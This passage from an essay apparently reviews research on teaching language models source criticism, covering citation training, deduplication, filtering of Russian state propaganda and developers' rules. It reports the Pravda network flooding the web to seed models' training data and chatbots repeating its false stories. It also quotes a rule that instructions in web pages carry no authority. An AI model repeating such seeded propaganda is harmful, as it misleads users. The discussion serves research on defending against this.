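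Of the four signs of source criticism, only the fourth, saying whose account an answer gives, should become easier with labels. None of these studies tested it, and none used claims in which the writer had an obvious stake. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest adding labels for the date and the type of source. Historians ask about both, and a date would at least distinguish a diary from a memoir.

### Naming the document behind an answer

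MeCo's labels help a model predict text from its source, but to attribute a claim, a model has to infer the source from the claim. In *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) called for models that could cite the training documents behind their answers. They also proposed a separate task of judging those documents, including whether each one is unbiased, whereas Nordic teaching of source criticism assumes that every source is biased.

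In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested a way to teach a model to cite its training documents. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people, gave each an identifier, and trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the documents, with the source document's identifier after each answer, and tested it on questions about the other half.

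When the identifier followed every sentence in training, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. For those answers, its first choice among 100,000 documents was right 47.3% of the time. With random numbers as identifiers, that figure was 39.8%.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model usually failed to cite the right one. It seemed to connect the identifier with the document as a whole, not with each fact in it. MeCo places its labels at the beginning, so a model trained that way may learn what a ministry tends to write without being able to attribute a particular claim to it. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved this problem but made the corpus about 80% longer. A solution with less overhead was to put the identifier at the end and train the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

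Each fact in the experiment appeared in exactly one document, so the model never had to deal with sources that conflicted or agreed. To save money, Khalifa and colleagues suggest teaching citation only for sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. But for source criticism, citations matter most when the source may be unreliable. A reader needs to know, for example, that the claim about the Wehrmacht's honour comes from Manstein.

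*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to real text from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers, with document titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of a document worked poorly when a question paraphrased a fact or combined several. The researchers therefore had a language model write additional training examples. Some were questions about what a named document said, and others were answers that cited the documents they came from. With these examples, the share of correct citations rose by up to 30.2 percentage points in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It was still rising when the additional text was 16 times as long as the original corpus, which suggests that good attribution for a corpus of trillions of tokens would require a very large amount of additional text.

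The benchmark counts a citation as correct if the document supports the statement. A model that blamed the demonstrators for the shooting and cited the ministry's announcement would get full marks. That answer would still be better than the laundering that Waight and colleagues describe, because the user could see who made the claim and discount it. But Shaier and colleagues warn that people tend to trust a statement more when it has a citation, and that few check the citation. Citing a self-interested source could therefore make its claim more persuasive.

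### Copies and their origins

Developers already remove many duplicates, mainly because repetition wastes computing power and encourages models to memorise text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that near-duplicates made up 3% of C4, a general web corpus, but almost 14% of RealNews, a collection of news articles. One group in C4 contained 250,933 nearly identical pages.

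Programs that detect duplicate text usually compare wording, and can miss a copy that an editor has shortened or a scanner has garbled. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) hand-labelled 27,210 articles from historical newspapers that had printed the same news agency stories, marking which articles shared an original. They used these labels to train and test a neural network, which also found many near-duplicates in modern web text that the standard method had missed. Historians do something similar when they check whether two chronicles depend on a third.

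After finding the copies, a developer has to decide how much they should count. According to the *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), developers usually compromise by letting a text's weight grow much more slowly than the number of its copies, often roughly with the logarithm of that number. The table applies some possible treatments to the 100 documents of the bridge corpus.

| Treatment of the ministry's 80 documents | Ministry's share of the corpus |
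|---|---|
| All of them count | 80% |
| The program recognises 50 as copies and keeps one of those | 61% |
| They count as 1 + ln(80), or about 5.4 documents | 21% |
| They count as one | 5% |

Deduplication could therefore change the model's answer more than any of the labels above, and it requires no judgment of the ministry's honesty. The second row shows how much this effect depends on catching reworded copies.

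Some developers' choices work against source criticism. The xGen-small developers record how often each document occurs and use the count as one of many signals of quality. Frequency may well be a good sign for a recipe or a piece of code, but it would also raise the rating of a ministry's announcement that had been widely reprinted. *K2-V2* (2025) describes keeping one document from each group of near-duplicates, preferring curated collections to Common Crawl and recent documents to older ones. A historian would usually keep the oldest copy, which is closest to the author and most likely to show who issued it. If a biotech company reposted an older government article, the preference for recent documents could lead to the government's own page being deleted and the company's copy being kept.

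All these methods identify copies by their text. No published method seems to weight documents by who issued them, which would be necessary to catch a press office that writes ten different articles to spread one claim.

### Removing a government's account

The simplest way to stop a source from influencing a model is to leave it out of the corpus. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) at the Latvian company Tilde describe removing Russian state propaganda from the training data for an open 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They believe they are the first to filter a training corpus in this way.

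Bergmanis and colleagues first removed websites on several blacklists, including Russian state media under European Union sanctions and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into language models' training data than to reach human readers. In an audit they cite, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

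The remaining Russian text contained a lot of hostile material about Ukraine and the West, so the researchers used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The developers' reason for treating Russian differently is good source criticism. Since March 2022, Russians have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine. Agreement among Russian websites about the war is therefore poor evidence of what Russians think, and even worse evidence of what happened. The developers could account for this because they knew the law, but a model would have great difficulty detecting it from the text alone.

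The second filter is much cruder than the reasoning behind it because it removes text by topic, whereas historians judge individual statements. It would probably delete a Russian historian's work on Stalin's purges, a soldier's complaint about his officers and an official's admission of heavy losses. The last two are statements against interest. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from discussion forums.

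Tilde applied the topic filter only to Russian, reasoning that people can express a range of views in the other languages. This is doubtful for Turkish, one of the 34 languages, since Turkish courts have jailed journalists for their reporting. Tilde also has its own perspective, as a company in a country that the Soviet Union occupied. The filter may still be right, but a test for source criticism should include claims from both sides of the conflict.

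Bergmanis and colleagues have not trained a second model without the filter or tested TildeOpen for propaganda or political bias, so nobody knows whether the filtering worked. They warn that the model may still occasionally repeat Russian propaganda. It could have learned some from copies on other sites or from text in other languages.

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) gives reason not to assume that these methods will work. The study tested how open models that developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users respond to Russian disinformation. In Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted the disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly, the opposite of what one might expect. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the make-up of the corpus, the languages it covers and the format of the prompt matter more than the model's nominal origin.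 One possible explanation is that a model needs plenty of exposure to Russian to recognise a false claim in it, in which case removing Russian political text could backfire. Of the work covered here, this study comes closest to testing self-serving claims, but it compared finished models and did not isolate any one training method.

### Delete or label

Deleting an interested source and labelling it have almost opposite advantages. If a developer deletes the ministry's 80 documents, the model can no longer favour the ministry's version because of repetition. But the model also loses the bridge's length, any admissions the ministry made, and most of its knowledge of how the ministry writes, so it might not recognise the ministry's style when a user pastes in a new announcement. Historians of the Wehrmacht kept the generals' memoirs for similar reasons.

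A labelled document keeps all this information available, but it also keeps its influence on answers to questions that mention no source. One formula from Fan and colleagues suggests a way to reduce that influence afterwards. They used it to strengthen the effect of a label:

adjusted chance of a word ∝ chance without the label × (chance with the label ÷ chance without the label)^γ

When γ is 1, the model answers as it would with the label, and a larger γ exaggerates the label's effect. Fan and colleagues mostly used 1.5. A negative γ would push the answer away from the source. Suppose a model gives the ministry's version a probability of 80% without a label and 99% with the ministry's address as the label. A γ of −1 would lower that probability to about 14%.

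This would discount everything the ministry said, whether or not it was self-serving. The model would become less confident in the ministry's figure for the length of the bridge, and in an admission that its soldiers had fired first. The method could therefore produce the first of the four signs while preventing the second. To do better, the developer would have to vary γ with the ministry's stake in each claim, and somebody or something would have to judge that stake.

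### Developers' written rules

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and they use such rules in fine-tuning. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's guidelines for Claude gives the example of trusting an established programming tool while being sceptical of content from unreliable websites. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should fairly describe the significant views on a disputed question, particularly those that reliable sources support. They should also treat instructions inside web pages and attached files as having no authority. This rule should stop an assistant from obeying instructions on a ministry's web page, but it doesn't affect whether the assistant believes the page.

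These passages concern a source's reliability, not its motives. A rule closer to the historian's would have the model account for what the source gains if people believe each claim, and give more weight to claims that hurt the source.

Even a well-written rule may have little effect. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had models rate the reliability of each source before updating their belief in its claim. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the study's reference ratings, so they were partly accurate. The changes in belief correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings but only 0.089 with the reference ratings. The models thus misrated many sources and made only partial use of their own ratings. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at taking the source into account.

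To apply a rule about sources, a model must also know the source. Source-aware training could teach it to identify the source when it answers from memory. A model with both kinds of training could name the document behind its answer, then assess what the author stood to gain before deciding what to tell the user. Nobody appears to have tried the combination.
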